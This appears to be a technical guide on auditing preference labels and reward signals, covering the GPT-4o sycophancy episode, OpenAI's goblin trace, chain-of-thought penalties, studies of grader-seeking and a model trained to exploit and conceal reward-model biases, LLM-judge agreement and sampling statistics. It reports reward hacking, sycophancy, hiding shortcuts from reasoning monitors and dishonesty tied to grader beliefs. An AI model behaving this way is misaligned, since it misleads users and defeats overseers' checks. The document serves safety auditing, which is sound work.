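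Policies also exploit scores that don't come from preference labels. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight kinds of task, five of which did not involve coding, where a model could score well by doing something unintended. Every model they tested did so at a non-negligible rate in most of the eight. Grok 4 had the highest rates and Claude models the lowest. Analysts therefore still need a reference when an automatic score replaces annotators.

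### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's usual measurements did not reveal the problem. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what the company had checked before the release.

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company did not report retraining the model without the new reward, so how much the ratings contributed remains uncertain.

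| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, including tests of behavior | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style |
| Evaluation specifically for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The A/B test couldn't serve as an independent reference because it measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and users who enjoy flattery could raise all three. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior already included the relevant part of the target, which was to avoid sycophancy, but no release test measured sycophancy.

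Expert testers assessed the model separately, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block releases over behavior problems, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That could help with advice people come to regret. But someone who never learns the advice was bad may stay satisfied, so long-term ratings also need checking against outcomes.

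### Tracing the goblins

Once someone notices a strange behavior, an analyst can trace it back to the reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually complete example. The company's models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

OpenAI's investigation began after users complained that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was overfamiliar. The company checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked it to include the words "goblin" and "gremlin". Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. An increase of that size in a rare word would hardly affect any general evaluation, and OpenAI did not consider it alarming at the time.

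Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called Nerdy produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The rate of mentions per response was therefore nearly 80 times as high with Nerdy as without it. That ruled out a general trend toward using the word, but it didn't show that the reward was the cause, because the personality's instructions asked for playful language and could have produced goblins on their own.

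OpenAI next tested the reward directly, using Codex, its coding agent, to collect outputs from reinforcement learning and compare those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with others written for the same task. Comparing within a task prevents a misleading result if some tasks both invite mentions of creatures and tend to earn high rewards. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

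That figure is the share of datasets in which the difference was positive, not the size of the difference. The outputs also differed in more than one word, and those with goblins may have been more playful throughout, which is what the reward was meant to encourage. An analyst could settle this with counterfactual pairs that replace the goblin with an equally playful metaphor. In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention such a test or explain whether people had preferred the creatures or the scoring system had picked up the habit in some other way. The trace therefore identifies a faulty reward, but not necessarily a faulty label.

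The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but goblins also appeared elsewhere. OpenAI tracked mentions of them during training with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. Habits learned in one setting can transfer to others, and reusing a model's outputs as training examples can strengthen them. A search of the examples used for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, found many goblins and gremlins. It also revealed other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

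OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions. Correcting a reward doesn't change the examples that earlier models wrote after training on it, so an analyst has to search those as well.

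The same steps would work for a more harmful habit if someone can define it well enough to count it. Mentions of goblins are easy to count because a text search finds them. Counting flattery would require an LLM judge or human readers at every step, and their mistakes could distort the comparison.

Before looking for a reward that caused a behavior, an analyst should also check that the behavior began during reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares stages of training and attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning. If a behavior is equally common before and after reinforcement learning, the rewards probably didn't create it, though they may have failed to remove it.

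### When a penalty depends on written reasoning

Developers who find an unwanted behavior may try to penalize it, but the penalty depends on its own label. For example, a developer who wants a model that doesn't take shortcuts might base the penalty partly on the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working toward an answer.

Training could then reduce the penalty either by making the model stop taking shortcuts or by making it stop mentioning them. A developer who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would record an improvement in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs a measure of shortcuts based on what the model did.

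Developers sometimes reward or penalize written reasoning by accident. OpenAI found that it had graded such reasoning by mistake, and concluded after an investigation that the effect on monitoring was unlikely to be substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines that conclusion and mentions that Anthropic had made similar mistakes, in one case affecting 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three models. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning.)

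The effect may depend on whether a penalty conflicts with the rest of the reward. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes a task in which a model must track coin flips. When a length penalty conflicted with writing out the steps, the model used abbreviations that readers could no longer interpret with confidence. A penalty on mentioning shortcuts could have a similar effect if shortcuts helped the model earn its main reward, because the model could avoid the penalty and keep that reward by using shortcuts without mentioning them.

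### Whether a policy follows its grader

Each behavior so far could be a habit that training happened to strengthen. A policy might instead learn a more general strategy of doing whatever it believes its grader rewards. Gao and colleagues thought 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

Tracing particular rewards may miss such a policy. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) deliberately built a model with one in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They trained a version of Llama on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited all but five of these biases, and the model exploited those five as well. Comparing rewarded outputs, as OpenAI did for the goblins, would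 not have explained those five, because no reward in that stage had favored them.

Automated interviews could get the model to mention reward model biases before the researchers trained it to conceal its behavior, but almost never afterward. One sparse autoencoder feature was active when the model exploited a bias, but in the original model that feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text. The researchers are unsure whether finding it would have led an auditor to the cause.

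Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measure the tendency from behavior instead. They change what a model believes about its grader and check whether its behavior changes to match. Because the model may doubt a claim made in the prompt, they train it further on synthetic papers, news articles and textbooks written as if the claim were true.

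One belief isn't enough, though. If the model reads that its grader likes a certain coding style and starts using it, it may have assumed that users like that style too. The researchers therefore give the grader and another party, such as users or the developer's leadership, opposite preferences. They train two copies of the model:

- The first copy learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and that the developer prefers ordinary loops.
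- The second copy learns the reverse.

The measure is the difference between the two copies in how often they use comprehensions:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader wants them, developer doesn't}) - \text{rate}(\text{developer wants them, grader doesn't})$$

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favor. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap. A general tendency to use comprehensions would raise both rates and so have little effect on the gap.

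Højmark and colleagues applied the test to checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and a fictional European regulation, the gaps stayed small and comparatively flat. The model had therefore become more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general.

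The same was true of honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more than the early one's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or task completion. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to exploit its rewards raised its average grader gap from 33 points to 86. They also trained three versions of the model to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On a test with short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for each version. The 33-point gap before any such training suggests analysts should compare a model with its own earlier checkpoints or a similar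 model rather than with zero.

The test measures what a policy responds to, not whether the label is valid. The grader preferences described in the documents are made up, so the result would be the same whether the real labels matched the target or rewarded flattery. A small gap doesn't show that the labels are valid either, because a policy can learn a rewarded habit, such as mentioning goblins, without any belief about its grader.

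A large gap makes faults in the label more serious. If annotators reward confident errors, a policy optimizing for its grader's approval may also make confident errors on topics the annotators never saw. Even a perfect label would not make such a policy safe, since it might behave differently when it predicted that its output would not be graded.

It also weakens the over-optimization test. A policy that detects an evaluation can give the answers it predicts the evaluator will reward, and the reference will rise along with the score. Analysts who find a growing grader gap should rely less on tests that look like grading and more on measurements the policy is unlikely to detect, such as whether code it wrote in ordinary use still worked a month later.

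## Choosing checks for a large preference dataset

A developer with 100,000 preference labels can't run every check on every pair, and doesn't need to. Computing costs often grow with the dataset. Embedding the answers or running a judge on every pair costs ten times as much for a million pairs as for 100,000. The number of pairs that experts need to check hardly grows. An estimate that takes 1,225 checked pairs from a very large dataset takes about 1,090 from a dataset of 10,000.

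Human effort grows with the number of questions analysts ask about the data. A larger dataset usually covers more languages, topics and groups of annotators, and analysts need a separate sample for each one that might have its own fault. They still have to state the target, decide whether a rewarded feature is a fault, and choose how much error they will accept.

| Method | Reference it needs | Human effort | Computing effort | Gaps it can miss |
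|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that flag mislabeled examples | None | Reading flagged pairs | Grows with the dataset | Any consistent bias |
| Feature search on the labels | Written target | Reading pairs for each feature | Grows, but only for embedding | Features that embeddings don't record, such as correctness |
| Rubric search on the reward model | Written target | Reading the rubrics | Many judge calls on a fixed sample | Features the judge can't recognize |
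| Edited pairs | A view on whether the feature should matter | Checking the edits | Fixed for each feature | Features that neither people nor a search proposes |
| Repeats and a "no preference" option | The same annotators | About 1,000 judgments | Very little | Biases that annotators hold consistently |
| LLM judge on every pair | Expert labels to correct it | A few hundred judgments or more | Grows with the dataset | Biases the judge shares with annotators, if nobody corrects it |
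| Expert checks | Experts with time | About 1,200 judgments, plus 200 per suspected group | Very little | Rare faults and the experts' own biases |
| Increasing optimization in steps | A measurement kept out of training | About 200 judgments per level | High, if it means training policies | Faults that appear only beyond the levels tested |
| Outcome study | Later events | Dozens to thousands of users per version | Low | Effects of single answers, and outcomes nobody records |

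Expert time is often the main expense. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, each expert review of a model's work took an average of 109 minutes and cost about $86. At that rate, 1,225 reviews would take more than 2,200 hours and cost about $105,000. Most chatbot answers are much quicker to check, but this expense is why developers so often use an LLM judge instead.

### How well LLM judges agree with experts

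Agreement depends heavily on what the judge has to decide. *MKA* (2026) evaluates AI agents with objective criteria, such as whether a computed value falls within a tolerance. The grader in *GDPval* judged whether a model's work was better than a professional's. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had 14 LLM judges predict which of two AI-written research proposals computer scientists would prefer. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) compared a judge with human experts on 10 pairs of AI-written research reports.

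| Task | Judge agrees with an expert | Two experts agree |
|---|---|---|
| Objective criteria (*MKA*) | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| Professional work (*GDPval*) | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| Research proposals, overall quality (*Ideation Arena*) | 59.5–72.6% | 56.8% |
| Research reports (*The Alien Space of Science*) | 68% | 58% |

The studies calculate agreement differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. In the last two, judges agreed with experts more often than the experts agreed with each other, but that is an easy standard to beat because either expert in a pair can depart from the consensus. Suppose each expert independently gives the consensus answer 70% of the time. Two experts then agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, but a judge that always gave the consensus answer would agree with each of them 70% of the time. The 68% in the last row is close to that 70%, although with so few pairs its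 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 80%. By the same calculation, ignoring ties, an ideal judge in *GDPval* would reach about 82%. The grader's 65.7% is about 16 points below that, though only about five points below the experts' agreement with each other.

The judges in *Ideation Arena* did worst on feasibility, where only three of the 14 exceeded 60%. Chen and colleagues suggest that judges have trouble spotting ideas that look plausible but have weak methods. Hurried annotators are likely to miss the same flaws. The *GDPval* grader, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, agreed with experts less when grading work by capable OpenAI models. All of these judges predate the best models of late 2026, so newer judges may do better.

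An LLM judge can still be a better reference than a second group of crowdworkers. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared both with experts who rated summaries. One judge had an agreement score of 0.65 on whether a summary was consistent with its source, while the crowdworkers scored −0.35, which is worse than chance. The judges also did better on coherence and relevance. On fluency, both the judges and the crowdworkers agreed with the experts less often than chance would predict.

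Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions that 100 people had each answered. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18 votes, and no number of similar judges could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right almost always. Some of those "errors" may be defensible readings, since Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagreed. But a test on preference pairs also gave about two effective votes. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot answers, a vote among eight untrained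 judges did worse than one small judge trained on human preferences.

### Why a shared bias hides the gap

An audit looks for disagreement, and a bias that the label shares with its reference produces none. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score for an answer as its true worth plus a bias plus noise. If a reward model's score has the same form, and both use the same scale, then

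$$r_{\text{reward model}} - r_{\text{judge}} = B_{\text{reward model}} - B_{\text{judge}} + \text{noise}$$

Subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels the response's true worth, which makes the comparison useful. But if both models add one point for length, that cancels too, and the analyst sees only noise.

If annotators chose a longer but less useful answer in 100 pairs, a judge that is right 80% of the time regardless of length would mark about 80 of those labels as wrong. A judge that shares the annotators' preference for longer answers might mark only 10. Automatic cleaning that relabels the data with this second judge's verdicts would strengthen the bias.

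In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such overlap by giving people, four reward models and three LLM judges the same edited pairs of answers. One answer in each pair had an exaggerated feature, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models and the LLM judges both favored vague answers much more than people did. On the pairs that tested vagueness, the reward models contradicted the human majority more than half the time. A developer who checked these reward models with one of these judges would probably have missed much of the problem.

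The results for flattery were different. The judges chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people and reward models each chose it about 50% of the time. On this test, the judges were less reliable than the models they might have been used to check. People also reward flattery, so the people in this study were an imperfect reference.

The same problem limits the automated search for reward model biases described earlier. The search kept a candidate bias only if the judge disfavored it, so it would miss any bias that the judge shared. Wang and colleagues expected the choice among capable judges to matter little because the biases they reported were plainly undesirable. That is reasonable for those biases, but it does not address any that the judge excluded.

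### Testing a judge on cases with known answers

Before relying on a judge, an analyst can test it on pairs whose better answer is already certain. These might be programs that pass or fail their tests, or sound answers into which someone has inserted an error. The test then adds a suspected bias:

1. Show the judge each plain pair in both orders, and count a choice only if it stays the same. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed this safeguard against judges that favor a position.
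2. Keep the pairs that the judge gets right. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) does this when it tests for 12 kinds of bias, so that a judge's ordinary mistakes don't count as bias.
3. Add the suspected feature, such as length or a confident tone, to the wrong answer and count how often the judge switches to it.
4. As a control, reword the wrong answer without adding the feature.
5. Add the feature to the right answer in other pairs, to catch a judge that penalizes it.

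Suppose the judge gets 180 of 200 plain pairs right. Among those 180, it switches to the wrong answer in 45 pairs when that answer is made longer, but in only nine when it is just reworded. Length then accounts for a 20-point loss of accuracy on those pairs, so the analyst shouldn't use this judge to look for a length bias.

Faults in the judge's instructions can produce similar errors. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the sample verdicts that a judge saw before grading. When most of the verdicts were positive, measured accuracy on one benchmark rose by 26.8 points for the same answers. Mostly negative verdicts caused no comparable fall. The study tested only one judge, but balancing the samples takes no extra effort.

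A judge may also repeat an error from the answer it is grading. The 2023 study found this with math problems, even when the judge solved the problem before grading. The judge did better when it wrote its own solution separately and then used that as a reference.

Judges may answer narrower questions more reliably, but not always. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared 19 judges with one another. In a single reading, two judges agreed on 76.7% of overall preferences and 76.5% of questions about 87 specific attributes. Agreement rose to 81.0% on the 20 attributes that individual judges had detected most often and most consistently. Passing a test on facts is weak evidence of how a judge handles tone or taste, which may have no known answers to test against.

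### Auditing 100,000 pairs

Suppose an analyst wants to know how many of 100,000 labels are wrong, meaning that experts with time to check would prefer the rejected answer. The experts see neither the label nor the judge's verdict. If the true error rate is about p, estimating it to within a margin m with 95% confidence takes

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.15 \times 0.85}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}225$$

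randomly chosen pairs, for an error rate of 15% and a margin of two points. Halving the margin would take four times as many.

This sample can still miss a serious fault in a small part of the data. If 2% of the pairs concern medication, the sample will include only about 25 of them. If 60% of the medication labels are wrong, the margin of error on that rate is about 19 points. The fault raises the overall error rate by only about 0.9 points, which is less than the overall margin.

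Suspected groups therefore need separate samples. Checking another 200 medication pairs would reduce the margin for that group to about seven points. The analyst must not simply add these pairs to the main sample, because medication would then be heavily overrepresented. Pooling all 1,425 pairs would give an error rate of about 21% instead of 15%. The correct overall figure weights each group by its share of the dataset:

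$$0.02 \times 60\% + 0.98 \times 14.1\% \approx 15\%$$

### Combining the judge with the experts

The analyst could instead run a judge on all 100,000 pairs and use the experts to correct its overall result. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the judge's average error on a small sample that experts have also checked, then subtracts that error from the judge's result on the full dataset.

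Suppose the judge marks 18% of all the labels as wrong. On the 1,225 pairs that experts checked, it marks 17% as wrong and the experts mark 15%. The judge is therefore two points too high on average, and the corrected estimate is

$$18\% - (17\% - 15\%) = 16\%$$

This is one point above the experts' own figure because the method adjusts for a chance difference between the sample and the whole dataset. By the judge's count, the sample happened to contain a slightly lower share of wrong labels.

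The gain is in precision. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance for yes-or-no labels. In simplified notation, the margin is

$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N} + \frac{d-b^2}{n}}$$

Here q is the share of labels the judge marks as wrong, N is the number of pairs that only the judge assessed, and n is the number the experts checked. On the checked pairs, d is the share on which the judge and experts differ, and b is the judge's average error. If they differ on 6% of the checked pairs, the margin is about 1.4 points, compared with 2.0 from the expert checks alone. A margin of two points would require only about 580 expert checks.

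A 6% disagreement rate is optimistic for open-ended answers, given the agreement rates above. The next table adds a hypothetical weaker judge that marks 35% of the labels as wrong and disagrees with the experts on 30%. The last column uses power tuning, which gives the judge less weight when it is less informative.

| Reference | Margin without tuning | Margin with tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
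| Experts and a judge that differs on 6% | 1.4 points | 1.3 points |
| Experts and a judge that differs on 30% | 2.9 points | 1.9 points |

Using the weak judge without tuning gives a worse estimate than ignoring it, but with tuning it helps slightly. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a rule of thumb that a judge reduces the number of expert labels needed by roughly R², the squared correlation between its verdicts and the experts'. The reduction is about 61% for the accurate judge and 8% for the weak one. The savings may also be limited when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. Kohli cites a 2025 proof that no correction can then save more than half the expert labels.

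An older approach corrects the judge's 18% using the judge's sensitivity and specificity. It gives nearly the same estimate, 16.2%, with a wider margin, about 1.6 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is the more precise of the two in large samples.

The correction requires the checked pairs to be a random sample of the dataset. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents take planted shortcuts, had people check two judges mainly on difficult cases. Where both judges had reached the same verdict, people agreed with it in 18 of 23 cases. The paper rightly says that this isn't an unbiased estimate of the judges' accuracy. Difficult cases help an analyst understand a judge's mistakes, but they belong in a separate sample.

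An average correction can also hide opposite errors. A judge might mark too many labels as wrong where annotators preferred short answers and too few where they preferred flattery. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each judge bias as an error concentrated in an identifiable group and corrects many groups at once. An analyst with a few suspected groups can apply prediction-powered inference to each one separately, if each has enough expert labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports such statistics only when there are at least 15 expert labels, because the method can perform badly with very few. A useful estimate usually needs far more than 15.

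Finally, the method corrects the judge only toward the experts. If the experts also favor confident answers, the corrected estimate will have their bias despite its small margin of error.

### A sensible order

For most preference datasets, it makes sense to start with the checks that cost least and use them to decide where to spend expert time:

1. Search the labels for rewarded features and the reward model for a rubric that describes it. At the same time, have experts read 100 random pairs without a list of suspected faults.
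2. Make edited pairs for each feature that seems to conflict with the written target, and test the reward model on them.
3. Have annotators repeat some judgments, and have experts check a random sample and a separate sample from each suspected group.
4. Run outcome studies on the doubts that would be most costly to get wrong and that experts can't settle by reading the answers.

The main reason for this order is that each step shortens the list for the next. If the search finds 30 features, 10 may conflict with the target, and the reward model may respond to only four of those. At 200 expert judgments per feature, checking four takes 800 judgments, while all 30 would take 6,000. The rubric search also needs relatively little data. Sodhi and colleagues found clear patterns with datasets much smaller than those used to train reward models. However, their method produces one rubric per domain,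 which they say can be too coarse for varied material. An analyst should therefore divide the dataset by type of request first.

The main argument against this order is that the cheap methods determine what the analyst looks for later. An analyst who relies on a feature search, for example, is unlikely to suspect that annotators reward false claims. The 100 random pairs in the first step provide some protection. A fault that affects 3% of the pairs has about a 95% chance of appearing in that sample at least once, though the experts still have to recognize it.

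Some checks also need to start early. A developer who is still gathering labels should schedule repeat annotations immediately, because annotators may be unavailable once collection ends. Outcome studies can take months, and for a product that gives medical advice they may need to start first. A developer who plans to reuse the labels shouldn't dismiss a feature just because it doesn't affect one reward model's scores, since it may affect the scores of the next model trained on the same labels.

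### When to stop

Checking could continue indefinitely, so the developer should set a limit for each kind of fault before seeing any results. The limit might be 10% for answers that are merely too long and 1% for dangerous medical advice. For each fault, checking can stop in one of three ways:

- The whole margin lies below the limit, so the labels are acceptable in that respect.
- The whole margin lies above the limit, so the developer should fix the labels instead of measuring the fault more precisely.
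- The margin includes the limit, but the developer would make the same decision either way.

Suppose experts find that 30% of the first 300 labels are wrong, with a margin of error of about five points. If the analyst will accept at most 10% wrong labels, the experts don't need to check the other 925. The analyst should choose such stopping points in advance, because someone who checks the results after every pair and stops as soon as they look favorable will accept too many bad datasets.

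This rule covers only the faults on the list. To find others, the analyst can keep reading random pairs until a fixed number in a row show no new kind of fault. If a particular fault doesn't appear in n random pairs, it probably affects less than about 3/n of the dataset. After 300 pairs, that limit is 1%, or 1,000 of the 100,000 labels. After 1,225 pairs, it is about 0.25%, or 250 labels. If even 250 bad labels of some kind would be unacceptable, the developer needs to search for that kind directly instead of relying on random checks.

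The results also go out of date. New annotators, different instructions or a new source of answers can introduce faults that the old sample couldn't contain. A new base model or stronger optimization can change which faults matter even though the labels stay the same, so the developer should repeat the tests on the reward model and the policy.
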